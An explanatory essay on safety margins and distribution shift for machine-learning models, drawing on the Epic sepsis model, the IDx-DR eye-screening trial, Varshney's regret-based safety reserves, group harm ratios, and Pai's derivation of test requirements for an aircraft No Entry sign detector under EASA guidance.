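Before treatment begins, when a warning is most useful, the model's AUC was 0.36 below Epic's best figure. With a drop that large, even a model with a perfect AUC before release could fall to 0.64 in use. Testing the model before release on predictions made before treatment is a better remedy, because the margin then only has to cover differences between hospitals and patients.

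### Epic's reply and the revised model

Epic objected that the 2021 study had skipped the tuning that hospitals should do before using the model. It also said the threshold of 6 suited a rapid response team that wants to check many patients, and that a higher one would suit doctors and nurses on the ward. A higher threshold would have reduced false alarms, but it would also have raised the share of missed cases above 67%. The AUC would have stayed at 0.63.

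Epic also pointed out that the model would have identified 183 patients who might otherwise have been missed, as Jercich reported in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. These patients had sepsis and hadn't received antibiotics in time. The model raised about 38 alerts for every such patient it identified. Whether the alerts are worth the work depends on what staff would otherwise be doing, which neither the AUC nor the sensitivity measures. Epic cited a study of 11,500 patients at Prisma Health in South Carolina that associated its system with a 4% reduction in sepsis deaths. Fewer deaths would matter more than a poor AUC, though an association alone doesn't establish that the alerts caused the reduction.

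In 2022 Epic released a revised model. According to *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm* in Becker's Hospital Review, it adopted Sepsis-3 as its definition of sepsis, and hospitals could now train it on their own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues tested locally trained versions on 227,091 encounters. The AUC ranged from 0.82 at Michigan to 0.92 at MetroHealth in Cleveland, compared with 0.83 to 0.86 in Epic's own tests. A margin of 0.04 would have covered the largest possible drop, from 0.86 to 0.82. The AUC was still 0.80 to 0.90 when the researchers counted only scores from before clinicians recognised sepsis.

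Local training reduces the distribution shift itself, which a safety margin doesn't do. All four health systems had trained the model locally, so we can't tell from their results how much of the improvement came from local training and how much from the new design.

False alarms remain common. When Wong, Currey and colleagues set the threshold at each site to catch 60% of cases, only 13% to 26% of flagged patients had sepsis. That threshold ranged from 14 to 37, so a hospital that copied another's setting could get very different results. The analysis also left out patients who developed sepsis in their first hour without a blood count, because Epic advises against relying on scores that early. These patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases at Michigan, and counting them as misses would reduce the sensitivity there from 60% to about 42%.

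A model's measured performance also depends on how its predictions are scored. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) tested the revised model without local training at three hospitals in the Boston area. Using each patient's highest score gave an AUC of 0.86. But patients without sepsis had much shorter stays, which gave them fewer chances to trigger a false alarm, and for patients with sepsis the method ignored any false alarms more than eight hours before onset. Judging scores hour by hour instead gave an AUC of 0.62 and 24 false alerts for every true one. Silencing repeat alerts for eight hours lowered the AUC to 0.53, probably because early false alarms suppressed later, useful alerts.

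Hospitals have been slow to switch to the revised model. In August 2025, Epic said that 95 healthcare organisations used it and more than 100 still used the original.

### An eye test with minimums fixed in advance

IDx-DR went through a different process. The program examines photographs of the retina for diabetic retinopathy, eye damage from diabetes that can cause blindness. It determines whether a patient should see a specialist, without a doctor reading the photographs. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised it in part on the results of a trial with performance goals set in advance. It was the first autonomous diagnostic AI the agency authorised in any field of medicine.

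*Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) enrolled 900 people with diabetes and no known retinopathy at ten primary care practices. Staff who had never photographed an eye took the pictures after four hours of training. Certified photographers then took wider, stereoscopic images, which experts at a reading centre in Wisconsin graded as the reference. IDx, the company that makes the program, paid for the trial, but an outside firm locked the software and blocked the company's access to it until the data were final.

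Of the 819 participants with complete results, 198 had more than mild retinopathy, and IDx-DR detected 173 of them. The published estimates come from a statistical model that also corrects the specificity, because the trial deliberately recruited high-risk patients.

| | Minimum in the statistical test | Goal for the estimate | Result | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 75% | 85% | 87.2% | 81.8–91.2% |
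| Specificity | 77.5% | 82.5% | 90.7% | 88.3–92.7% |

To succeed, the trial had to rule out a sensitivity below 75% and a specificity below 77.5%, with at most a 2.5% chance of error for each. In effect, the lower end of each 95% confidence interval had to exceed the minimum, and both did comfortably. The paper emphasises the higher goals of 85% and 82.5%, which the estimates also exceed. But the lower limit for sensitivity, 81.8%, is below 85%, so the trial is strong evidence that sensitivity was above 75% in patients like these, and much weaker evidence that it was above 85%.

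### What the confidence limit covers

Requiring the lower limit to pass builds in a safety margin for sampling error. With $n$ patients and a minimum of $p_0$, the usual approximation says that the observed share $\hat{p}$ must satisfy

$$\hat{p} \ge p_0 + 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p_0(1-p_0)}{n}}.$$

For a minimum of 75% and 198 patients with the disease, the right-hand side is 81%, a margin of 6 points. With ten times as many patients, 77% would be enough, a margin of 2 points. The drop from distribution shift would stay the same, so a larger trial would allow a device to pass with a smaller margin to absorb that drop.

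IDx-DR had some reserve because its lower limit for sensitivity was 6.8 points above the minimum. The rule didn't require this reserve, and a device with a lower limit of 75.1% would also have passed.

The trial dealt with shift mainly by testing the device in ordinary practices with ordinary staff. An almost identical version of IDx-DR had reached a sensitivity of 97% on a laboratory dataset, about 10 points higher than in the trial. Abràmoff and colleagues put the difference down to the trial's more demanding reference standard, less skilled photographers and less selected patients. A developer with only the laboratory result would have needed a margin of about 10 points to cover the drop. The trial measured performance after most of that drop had already occurred.

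A clinic with different patients may still see a further drop. Among trial participants whose lenses were cloudy or impossible to grade, the researchers could not fully analyse 29%, compared with 5% of the others. A clinic with many cataract patients should therefore expect more trouble getting usable photographs. *Real-world performance of the AI diagnostic system IDx-DR* describes the device's use outside primary care, on inpatients at a specialist diabetes centre in Karlsburg, Germany, who may differ considerably from people visiting a family doctor.

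Results from Dutch diabetes care depended heavily on the grading standard. *The Role of Artificial Intelligence in the Diagnosis and Management of Diabetic Retinopathy*, a review, reports a sensitivity of 91% under one European standard and 68% under an international one, with specificities of 84% and 86%. The first sensitivity is higher than in the American trial, but the second is below that trial's minimum of 75%. As with sepsis, a minimum requirement is of little use unless it specifies how the disease is defined.

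Innolitics, which publishes summaries of FDA filings, lists a 2022 version of IDx-DR that its manufacturer tested on data from the original trial. Sensitivity was 87.7% and specificity 90.1%. Reusing the data allows a direct comparison with the old version, but it doesn't show how patients or cameras have changed since 2017.

Also, preset goals protect patients only if missing them has consequences. For another eye-screening device, the lower confidence limits had to reach 82% for sensitivity and 87% for specificity, according to Innolitics. With two photographs per eye, the lower limit for specificity was 85.2%, but the filing described the shortfall as posing no risks. Missing a specificity goal mostly leads to unnecessary referrals, which are less serious than missed disease, but the developer could have allowed for that when choosing the goal.

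### Checking performance after release

When the FDA created a device category for IDx-DR, it required a description of the patients and clinical setting in which the developer tested the device (*De Novo Classification Request for IDx-DR*). A clinic can compare that description with its own patients, but it can't tell how far performance will fall.

On September 30, 2025, the FDA asked the public how to measure and evaluate AI medical devices after release. It was interested in "identifying and managing performance drift", including by detecting changes in a device's inputs and outputs (quoted in Newberger, 2025, *Request for Comments*). It also asked which performance measures and time frames to use and what part expert reviewers should play, according to Fenwick's *FDA Requests Public Comment on How to Measure and Manage Performance*. Comments were due by December 1, 2025, and the request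 itself imposed no new duties on developers.

Monitoring inputs and outputs is relatively easy because nobody has to know the correct diagnoses. It can show that a clinic's patients have become older or that its referral rate has doubled, but not whether the device is now missing more disease. Patients whom IDx-DR clears don't normally go on to a specialist, so its misses usually go undetected. In the trial, 25 of the 581 people it cleared had more than mild retinopathy, so a clinic with similar patients would have to re-examine about 23 cleared people to find one miss.

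A sepsis model can also influence the data researchers use to judge it. An alert may prompt a doctor to order antibiotics and cultures, and researchers use those orders to help identify sepsis under Sepsis-3, so the alert can help make the model's prediction appear correct. Wong, Currey and colleagues acknowledge this problem in their study, though sepsis rates at their sites stayed close to historical levels after the revised model was introduced, which suggests that the effect was small.

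A hospital can avoid the problem by running a model silently before using it. Dutta and colleagues did this at nine hospitals in the Mass General Brigham system from March to August 2024. The locally trained model scored real patients every 15 minutes, but clinicians never saw the scores. A silent run lets a hospital measure most of the drop on its own patients before anyone acts on an alert, so the margin only has to cover sampling error and any later changes.

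## Varshney's safety reserves

A hospital can run a model silently on the patients it will serve, but a developer who must choose a model before knowing who will use it can only consider the conditions it might meet. In *Engineering Safety in Machine Learning*, Varshney (2016) proposed a way to build a reserve into that choice, and Varshney and Alemzadeh developed the idea further.

Varshney defines safety as reducing or minimising risk and epistemic uncertainty about harmful events. An unwanted outcome counts as a harm only if its severity for people exceeds some threshold, so a wrong diagnosis may qualify while a badly compressed video doesn't. Risk is the expected severity of the outcome when the probabilities are known. *Epistemic uncertainty* is ignorance of the probabilities themselves, which more information could in principle remove. A developer who knows that 20% of a hospital's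 patients have pneumonia faces risk. A developer who doesn't know which hospital will buy the model faces epistemic uncertainty as well.

Ordinary training addresses only the risk. It selects the model with the lowest average loss on the training data, on the assumption that later cases will come from the same distribution. Even if they do, the training data may lack some rare kinds of case, and the model's answers on those cases depend entirely on assumptions built into its design.

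Varshney turned to Möller and Hansson (2008) for remedies. Their *Principles of engineering safety* sorts 24 engineering principles into four strategies: safety reserves, inherently safe design (removing the hazard), safe fail (failing without doing harm) and procedural safeguards such as audits and training.

### The two formulas

Let $\theta$ stand for what the developer doesn't know about the conditions of use, such as how common a disease will be. Write $R(h,\theta)$ for the risk of model $h$ under condition $\theta$, and $R^*(\theta)$ for the risk of the best model the developer could have chosen had they known $\theta$. The developer then picks $h$ to limit, or to minimise, one of two quantities:

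$$\max_\theta \frac{R(h,\theta)}{R^*(\theta)} \qquad\text{or}\qquad \max_\theta \big(R(h,\theta) - R^*(\theta)\big).$$

Each formula covers both parts of the definition, risk and epistemic uncertainty. $R$ accounts for risk by averaging over cases. The maximum accounts for epistemic uncertainty by using the least favourable condition, which requires no probabilities for the conditions.

Varshney offers the ratio as a counterpart of the safety factor and the difference as a counterpart of the safety margin, but the analogy is loose. A bridge is safer when its safety factor is larger, whereas the ideal ratio here is 1 and the ideal difference is 0. Varshney's measures also compare a model with the best possible one, while Roebling compared the Brooklyn Bridge's cables with their load.

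The formulas don't specify how large the ratio or difference may be, or which conditions to include. Choosing the conditions is harder. Varshney and Alemzadeh describe a model that predicts which IBM employees will resign in the next six months. Some employees had joined when IBM bought their company, under contracts that required them to stay for a fixed period. Features related to those contracts were useful for predicting past resignations, but the pattern was not going to last. The developers noticed this because they had insisted on a model made of readable rules. With an unreadable model, they might never have thought to include "the contracts have run out" among the values of $\theta$, and the maximum would not have covered it.

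### Two models and three rules

Suppose a developer has two programs for reading X-rays and doesn't know whether the buyer will have new scanners or old ones. Old scanners give poorer images, so even the best possible program makes more mistakes on them. Risk here is the share of patients the program misdiagnoses.

| | Best possible | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk with new scanners | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.08 |
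| Risk with old scanners | 0.10 | 0.14 | 0.11 |
| Largest difference from the best | – | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Largest ratio to the best | – | 1.4 | 2.0 |
| Highest risk | 0.10 | 0.14 | 0.11 |

The models tie under the difference rule, because model A falls short by 0.04 with old scanners and model B by 0.04 with new ones. A ranks higher under the ratio rule, because B makes twice as many mistakes as necessary with new scanners. But A misdiagnoses 14% of patients in the harder condition, so if the hospital can accept a risk of at most 0.12, only B is acceptable.

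So a reserve measured against the best possible model doesn't ensure an acceptable level of harm. Tightening the reserve can fix this, but it can also rule out acceptable models. To guarantee a risk of at most 0.12 where the best possible risk is 0.10, the developer would have to cap the difference at 0.02 or the ratio at 1.2. With new scanners, those caps would require a risk of at most 0.06 or 0.048, respectively, even though 0.12 would be acceptable. Either cap would therefore reject both models, including B, whose risk never exceeds 0.11. And if the best possible risk with a third kind of scanner were 0.13, no cap could guarantee 0.12.

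The acceptable level has to come from outside the formulas. Varshney and Alemzadeh observe that society and the field of application often set it, and that the public tolerates far more deaths on the roads than in commercial aircraft. In the terms used for the clinic, 0.12 is the limit, and B has a safety margin of 0.01 if the two listed conditions are the only ones that can occur.

### The case for comparing with the best

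A limit on risk can be impossible to meet if it is set without considering how difficult the task is. If the hospital required a risk of at most 0.08, no program could meet the limit with old scanners, and the hospital would have to reject a nearly perfect program along with a carelessly built one. Rejecting them all may be the right decision, particularly if a doctor can read the X-rays instead. But if nobody would read them otherwise, it helps to know that B's risk is within 0.01 of the lowest possible with old scanners, and that better scanners would help more than further work on the program.

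Difficulty can also distort the choice between models. *Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust Machine Learning under Distribution Shift* (Agarwal and Zhang, 2022) gives a small example. The quantity to predict is always 0.1 in one condition, and is 0 or 1 with equal probability in the other. In the random condition, even the best guess, 0.5, has a risk (expected squared error) of 0.25. The developer must use a single guess for both conditions, either 0.3 or 0.6. Guessing 0.3 has a risk of 0.04 in the steady condition and 0.29 in the random one, while guessing 0.6 has risks of 0.25 and 0.26. A developer who minimises the highest risk will choose 0.6, which lowers the risk by 0.03 in the random condition but raises it by 0.21 in the steady one. A developer who minimises the largest difference in risk from the better guess in each condition will choose 0.3. This seems more sensible, because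 most of the error in the random condition is noise that no guess can remove and that shouldn't determine the choice.

*Regret* is the usual name for this difference between a model's risk and the lowest achievable risk. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) studies agents that learn from rewards and may pursue the wrong goal in unfamiliar situations. It proves that an agent's policy stays within a chosen distance of the best possible reward under every distribution shift if and only if the policy's largest expected regret is within that distance of the lowest achievable. The difference rule is therefore the right one for someone who wants the best available behaviour in every condition, but the theorem doesn't establish whether that behaviour is good enough.

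The choice of rule matters more in some problems than in others. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization* (2025) compares the rules for a newsvendor, a seller who must order stock before knowing the demand. Ordering to minimise regret reduced the largest regret by much more than it reduced the worst-case profit. *Regret-Optimal Wasserstein-Robust Linear Regression* (Nietert and Kuhn, 2026) shows that, for linear regression, minimising the highest risk also achieves the best rate for regret as the shift becomes very small. With larger shifts, it can do worse in some problems, by a factor that depends on the number of dimensions.

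Agarwal and Zhang also give an example in which the difference rule arguably picks the wrong model. Three models have risks of 0, 0.5 and 0.51 in one condition and 1, 0.9 and 0.4 in another (the 0.51 stands for anything slightly above 0.5). The lowest risks are 0 and 0.4, so the models' largest differences from the lowest risk are 0.6, 0.5 and 0.51, and the difference rule selects the second model. The third model is only 0.01 worse than the second in the first condition and 0.5 better in the other, and Agarwal and Zhang call it "arguably the right choice". The ratio rule does even worse. The lowest risk in the first condition is zero, so any model that makes mistakes there has an infinite ratio. The rule therefore selects the first model, which has the highest risk of the three in the second condition.

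A developer can use an absolute limit to decide which models are fit for release, and then use regret to help choose among those that pass.

### Finding the best achievable risk

To apply either formula, the developer needs $R^*(\theta)$, which *Efficient Stochastic Approximation of Minimax Excess Risk Optimization* (2023) notes is typically unknown. The paper proposes training a separate model for each condition and using that model's risk as the benchmark. This benchmark can err only by being too lenient, because a trained model is never better than the best one in its family. If the best model the developer trained for old scanners had a risk of 0.13, model A would appear to be 0.01 above the lowest achievable risk when it is really 0.04 above it.

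Training a model for each condition also requires data that represent each condition. Agarwal and Zhang show that a developer can sometimes get by with the original training data, by giving more weight to the cases that would be more common in use. Suppose that no case is more than $B$ times as common in use as in training, and that there are $n$ training cases. Leaving out some technical terms, the model $\hat f$ that their method selects satisfies, with high probability,

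$$\max_\theta \text{Regret}(\hat f,\theta) \;\le\; \min_f \max_\theta \text{Regret}(f,\theta) + O\!\left(\frac{B}{\sqrt n}\right).$$

The first term on the right is the smallest worst-case regret that any single model can achieve, and more data won't reduce it. If A and B were the only programs available, each judged against the best possible risks in the table, this term would be 0.04. The second term shrinks with more data but grows with $B$. If images from old scanners make up 5% of the training data but all of the cases after deployment, $B$ is at least 20, and the developer needs 400 times as many training cases to get the same second term as with no shift. If the training data contain no such images, $B$ is infinite and the bound is useless, even though kinds of case missing from the training data are one of Varshney's main reasons for wanting a reserve.

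"Best achievable" also depends on what information the models receive. *Learning Across Heterogeneous Feature Spaces with Group Robustness* (2026) considers groups of patients for whom doctors have recorded different tests. It proves that recording extra tests can lower the best achievable loss but can't raise it, provided the models can ignore them. If a hospital starts recording a new blood test, the measured regret of its old model may therefore rise, even though the model still makes the same number of mistakes.

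### A limit on harm to one group

Varshney and Alemzadeh also use a safety factor to compare groups of people. They suggest that the risk of harm for a protected group, defined for example by race or gender, should be at most 5/4 of the risk for everyone else. If $L$ is the harm from a prediction,

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[L \mid \text{protected group}]}{\mathbb{E}[L \mid \text{everyone else}]} \le \frac{5}{4}.$$

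The ratio should compare average harm per person, but the formula printed in their paper adds up the harm in each group without dividing by the group's size. If the protected group makes up 10% of the population, the printed formula would allow its members to suffer more than 11 times as much harm per person as everyone else. Varshney's earlier paper has a different error. It requires the same ratio to be at least 4/5, so a model would pass if it harmed the protected group twice as much as others and fail if it harmed that group half as much.

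Both numbers come from the four-fifths rule, which US regulators have used to screen hiring practices. They compare each group's selection rate with the highest group's rate, and treat a ratio below four-fifths as a warning sign. *Limitations of Four Fifths Rule* (Raghavan and Kim, 2024) gives the example of an employer that selects 67% of Black applicants and 90% of white applicants. The ratio is 74%, so the practice fails.

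But a minimum of 4/5 on a good outcome is not the same as a maximum of 5/4 on a bad one. Watkins, McKenna and Chen (2022), in *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact*, point out that the ratio generally changes when it is calculated from the bad outcome instead of the good one. If an employer selects 90% of one group, the four-fifths rule allows it to select as little as 72% of a second group. It would then reject 28% of the second group and 10% of the first, a ratio of 2.8. A 5/4 limit on rejections would be much stricter, since the employer could reject at most 12.5% of the second group. But if the employer selects only 10% of the first group, the 5/4 limit would let it reject everyone in the second, because the ratio of rejection rates would be 100 to 90, or 1.11.

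The rule always had limited legal standing, which has since weakened. Watkins and colleagues note that courts give more weight to tests of statistical significance than to the rule. In June 2026 the US Justice Department concluded that the federal guidelines behind the rule are unlawful because they encourage decisions based on race. OPM, the federal personnel agency, then removed references to the guidelines from its regulations. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission has sent the White House a proposal to withdraw the guidelines, which is now under review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. The 5/4 figure was always a borrowed convention, and a developer who keeps it now has less outside authority to cite.

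The group limit is relative, like the first two formulas. A model that harms 40% of both groups passes, while one that harms 3% of the protected group and 2% of everyone else fails. The developer could make the second model pass by raising the 2% to 2.4%, which would harm more people without making the protected group any safer. A developer who cares about the amount of harm also needs an absolute limit for each group.

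A limit on outcomes can still be useful, as Varshney and Alemzadeh's own example shows. They worked on a model for approving loans for solar panels to poor people in rural India. Using applicants' surnames, which in that region strongly indicate religion and caste, raised accuracy by a couple of percentage points but made the decisions less fair. Removing the surnames was not enough, because other features may carry the same information. A limit on the results for each group applies whatever features the model uses.

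However, the limit doesn't specify how often a test may wrongly pass a model, so a developer can meet it by luck. Suppose a model harms 15% of the protected group and 10% of everyone else, a true ratio of 1.5. In a test with 200 people from the protected group and a very large number of others, the measured ratio would be 1.25 or less nearly one time in five.

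## An aircraft braking aid: deriving the margin from an accident rate

Civil aviation has an established procedure for setting an acceptable level of risk, which Varshney's formulas don't supply. Engineers list the ways an aircraft function can fail, rate how serious the effects would be, and set a maximum probability for each failure, with lower limits for worse effects. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025) uses one of these limits to derive the score a neural network must reach in testing and the number of images needed to measure that score.

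The network is part of an emergency braking system for taxiing aircraft, which Pai adapted from a 2024 case study by Dmitriev, Rhein and colleagues. A camera films the way ahead, and the network detects the No Entry signs that mark restricted parts of an airport. When the system confirms a sign, it warns the crew. It can also apply the brakes, but Pai's derivation covers only the warning.

### From flights to images

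Pilots are supposed to spot the signs themselves, and the warning is a backup in case they are distracted. A faulty warning therefore counts as a minor failure, with a permitted rate of one per 1,000 flight hours. A fault tree, a diagram of how failures of parts combine into a failure of the whole, divides this allowance among the components. The allowance for missed signs is $4\times10^{-4}$ per flight, a tenth of the total for an average four-hour flight. An average flight passes two No Entry signs, so Pai halves the figure to $2\times10^{-4}$, or one missed sign in 5,000.

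Pai states this limit per taxi operation, but it is in effect a limit per sign. At an airport where a flight passes six signs instead of two, a detector that just met the limit for each sign would reach three times the allowance per flight.

Assigning software a failure probability is unusual in aviation, where the standards for ordinary software call for a rigorous development process instead. A trained network also always gives the same answer for the same image, so its mistakes aren't random in the way that a wire breaking is. Pai therefore takes the randomness from the images. Each image appears with some frequency, and the failure probability is the total frequency of the images that the network gets wrong. This probability changes if the mix of images changes, even if the network stays the same.

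The system judges each sign from 12 successive images and confirms it if the network detects it in at least six. It misses the sign if the network fails on seven or more. If the network misses each image with probability $p$, independently of the others, then

$$P(\text{sign missed}) = \sum_{i=7}^{12}\binom{12}{i}\,p^i(1-p)^{12-i}.$$

Setting this equal to $2\times10^{-4}$ gives a tolerable miss rate in use of about 0.124 per image. Pai requires a miss rate of at most 0.10 on test images, which leaves a safety margin of 0.024.

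| Miss rate per image | Where it comes from | Chance of missing a sign |
|---|---|---|
| 0.100 | Required in testing | $5.0\times10^{-5}$ |
| 0.112 | Half the safety margin used up | $1.0\times10^{-4}$ |
| 0.124 | Limit in use | $2.0\times10^{-4}$ |
| 0.130 | 3 points worse than in testing | $2.7\times10^{-4}$ |
| 0.200 | 10 points worse than in testing | $3.9\times10^{-3}$ |

Lowering the miss rate per image from 0.124 to 0.10 removes only a fifth of the missed images, but it cuts the chance of missing a sign to a quarter. The largest term in the sum contains $p^7$, so a small change in $p$ in either direction has a magnified effect. If the miss rate per image doubled from 0.10 to 0.20, the system would miss signs almost 80 times as often, which is nearly 20 times the permitted rate.

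The limit of 0.124 depends on the confirmation rule as much as on the safety objective. If five detections were enough, the network could miss about 17% of images, and if one were enough, about 49%. Requiring fewer detections would also produce more false warnings, but the derivation doesn't count those, so a developer could relax the rule until a poor network passes. Pai acknowledges that leaving out false detections makes the requirements more optimistic than they should be.

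The limit also depends on the formula used. Dmitriev and colleagues used the Poisson distribution, an approximation to the binomial, to derive a limit of 0.19 with a five-detection rule. By the binomial formula, a network at that limit would miss one sign in 2,500, twice the permitted rate.

### How many test images

The 0.10 is a measured rate, and the true rate may be higher. To allow for this, Pai multiplies the 0.024 by a "margin of safety" of 0.5, which gives a sampling tolerance of 0.012. The name is confusing because the 0.5 is the share of the safety margin allotted to sampling error. A larger value would be less cautious, and a value of 1 would leave no margin for any other cause.

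Hoeffding's inequality converts the tolerance into a number of images. Suppose a developer tests a fixed network on $\eta$ independent images and scores each one 0 or 1. Write $\hat{R}$ for the measured miss rate and $R$ for the true one. The inequality states that

$$P\big(|\hat{R}-R|>\varepsilon\big)\le 2e^{-2\eta\varepsilon^2}.$$

The developer wants the right-hand side to be no larger than the permitted error rate $\delta$. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

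$$\eta\ge\frac{1}{2\varepsilon^2}\ln\frac{2}{\delta}.$$

Pai chooses $\delta = 0.001$. With $\varepsilon = 0.012$, the logarithm is 7.601 and $2\varepsilon^2$ is 0.000288, so the developer needs 26,393 images.

Because $\varepsilon$ is squared, halving it to 0.006 quadruples the number of images required, to about 105,600. Raising the confidence by reducing $\delta$ tenfold, to 0.0001, adds only about 8,000 images if $\varepsilon$ stays at 0.012.

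Pai sets $\delta$ to 0.001 to match the order of magnitude of the safety objective, $2\times10^{-4}$. But the objective applies every time an aircraft approaches a sign, while $\delta$ applies once, to the draw of test images. If that draw is misleading, the network may be too weak for as long as it stays in service. Since a smaller $\delta$ has so little downside, there is little reason to tie it to the safety objective.

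The inequality is also pessimistic, as Pai points out, because it holds for any distribution of scores between 0 and 1. That includes the scores of a network that misses half its images, for which the measured rate varies most between test sets. For a miss rate near 0.10, the usual normal approximation gives about 6,800 images for the same tolerance and $\delta$.

A developer who measures exactly 0.10 on 26,393 independent images can be confident that the true rate on images of that kind is at most 0.112. That leaves 0.012 for distribution shift, which is small compared with the drops measured elsewhere. The best CIFAR-10 classifier lost almost 3 percentage points on newly collected pictures, and IDx-DR's sensitivity was about 10 points lower in the clinic than in the laboratory. Those drops came from different tasks, so they don't predict what would happen at an airport, but a drop of either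 size would put this network over its limit.

Collecting more images would help only a little, since even a perfect measurement would leave at most 0.024 for shift. To cover a 10-point rise in the miss rate with the same sampling tolerance, the developer would have to require a miss rate of at most 0.012 in testing. By the basic rule, the size of the expected drop should determine the margin, but in Pai's derivation 0.10 is a convenient value below 0.124, and the allowance for shift is whatever remains after sampling error.

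### Twelve views of the same sign

Successive images of a sign are very similar. The design assumes that an aircraft taxis at up to 30 knots, that the camera can pick out a sign from 85 metres, that the pilot takes 3 seconds to react, and that the aircraft can brake at 6 metres per second squared. Reacting and braking take about 66 metres, which leaves about 19 metres, or 1.2 seconds, for detection. Twelve images in that time would be about a tenth of a second apart. If low sun or a parked truck hides the sign in one image, it probably hides it in the next.

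Suppose that in one approach out of every 1,000 the network misses all 12 images, and that in the other 999 it misses images independently at a rate just under 0.10. Its average miss rate is 0.10, so it meets the test requirement. But it misses at least one sign in 1,000, five times the permitted rate. A stricter per-image requirement might not help. A network that missed all 12 images in that one approach and none in the other 999 would have a miss rate of 0.001 per image and would still miss signs five times too often.

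Assuming that misses are independent greatly reduces the number of test images needed. *Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems* (2023) sets a limit of $10^{-4}$ per approach for a network that detects runways. By Hoeffding's inequality, measuring a miss rate to within 0.0001 at the same $\delta$ would take about 380 million images. If a failure requires seven misses in 12 images, a limit of that order allows a per-image miss rate of 0.124, which a developer can check with thousands of images. This conversion is wrong if misses come in clusters.

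Clustering can also reduce the effective size of the test set. A developer could collect 26,400 images by using all 12 from each of 2,200 approaches. If the model either succeeded on all 12 images from an approach or failed on all 12, the test set would be equivalent to only 2,200 independent images. The sampling tolerance would then be 0.042, which is more than the safety margin.

Pai concedes that the images aren't independent but argues that the independence assumption serves only to define the requirements, which meet the safety objective by construction. Developers must then verify the finished system on real, correlated sequences without assuming independence. Pai also argues that random misses lie between the best case, a network that is always right, and the worst, one that is always wrong. A network that meets requirements derived from random misses should therefore also meet the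 safety objective.

The per-image requirement alone can't support that conclusion, because the network that fails completely in one approach per 1,000 also lies between the two extremes, and it passes at 0.10 while missing too many signs. The defence still holds because Pai's ten requirements include the safety objective itself, that the system must miss fewer than two signs in 10,000. A developer who verifies this on real approaches doesn't have to assume anything about successive images, but the guarantee then comes from that test rather than from the per-image requirement.

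Such a test is demanding but not hopeless. With $\delta = 0.001$, the developer would need about 34,500 independent approaches without a missed sign. That is not many more than 26,393 images would require if each had to come from a separate approach to count as independent. However, a system that really missed only one sign in 20,000, as the formula predicts at a miss rate of 0.10, would pass only about 18% of the time. Allowing a few misses would make the test fairer to good systems but require more approaches. The per-image target is still useful during development, because engineers can aim for it long before they can test tens of thousands of approaches.

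### Where the images come from

This assumes that the test images represent the ones the camera will take in use. As a safeguard, Pai has the developer carefully describe the operating conditions, including how often each occurs, and then sample from that description. The description should also state how long the conditions are likely to stay the same. The system should keep images taken outside those conditions from reaching the network.

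Checking that a dataset matches such a description is difficult. The MLEAP Consortium's *Machine Learning Application Approval* (2024) reports on a two-year project for the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), in which Airbus Protect and two partners tested methods for assessing whether data are complete and representative. Most had been designed for other purposes, none measured these properties directly, and all needed careful expert analysis. The 0.012 left for shift therefore can't be compared with a measured distance between the test images and the real ones.

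Unusual images could also use up that reserve. Pai regards failures on disturbed or abnormal images, such as a sign half covered in snow, as evidence that the developer described the operating conditions badly. As future work, the paper proposes dividing the 0.124 between these failures and ordinary ones. If these failures accounted for 0.012 and the test set contained none of them, they would use up the safety margin before any other shift occurred.

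Pai also applies Hoeffding's inequality to the generalization gap to decide how large the training set should be. But the inequality requires a network that was fixed before the images were drawn, and training adjusts the network to fit the training images.

The usual repair is to demand a guarantee that holds for every network that training could have produced. If there are $N$ of them, the chance that at least one has a misleading score is at most $N$ times the chance for a single network, so the requirement becomes

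$$\eta\ge\frac{1}{2\varepsilon^2}\ln\frac{2N}{\delta}.$$

A small network with a million parameters, each stored in 32 bits, has $2^{32{,}000{,}000}$ possible settings. If $N$ counts all of them, the formula gives a requirement of about 77 billion images. Pai's figure of 26,393 is valid only for images that were not used to build the network. If the developer uses the test images to choose among 100 finished networks, $N$ is 100, and the requirement rises by about 16,000 images.

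### What European guidance asks for

EASA's *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications*, whose latest final version is Issue 2 from March 2024, also calls for a margin but doesn't set its size. Applicants should provide numerical bounds on the generalization gap, check them on test data, and use the gap to specify margins on their performance requirements. If a loose bound would make the margins too large, they can constrain the training further to get a tighter bound, or change the design of the system around the model. Pai's rule of six detections out of 12 is one such design choice, since it lets a system tolerate a fairly weak detector.

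EASA accepts that theoretical bounds for large neural networks are often too loose to use without an unreasonable amount of training data. The MLEAP Consortium adds that some of the measures behind such bounds are negatively correlated with generalization, so a network that scores better on these measures may do worse on new data. For now, EASA points applicants towards bounds calculated from a large separate test set, as in Pai's calculation for test images. It also warns that improving a model after testing may invalidate the test set, in which case the developer needs a new one.

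The guidance describes the generalization gap as the difference between performance observed during development and performance that the developer can guarantee in operation. The formulas that follow assume that the training data come from the same distribution as the cases in operation, so a margin based on them does not cover the drop from distribution shift, even though the gap as described seems to include it. For shift, EASA relies on a description of the operating conditions and on data recorded in service. Applicants should repeat the original safety analysis with the recorded data to see whether the safety margin is eroding.

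EASA also wants designers who duplicate a component for reliability to check that the copies' errors are uncorrelated. This check is relevant to Pai's 12 images, because taking 12 images of one sign serves much the same purpose as using 12 copies of a detector. A developer could measure how often misses occur together in real approaches before relying on the binomial formula.

EASA (2026) has released a draft of Issue 3 that extends the guidance to more autonomous systems and further AI techniques. It took comments on the draft until August 12. The agency proposed a first set of detailed specifications in November 2025. A second proposal, planned for 2026, was to apply the framework to the rules for particular areas of aviation (Bailey, 2025, *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation*).

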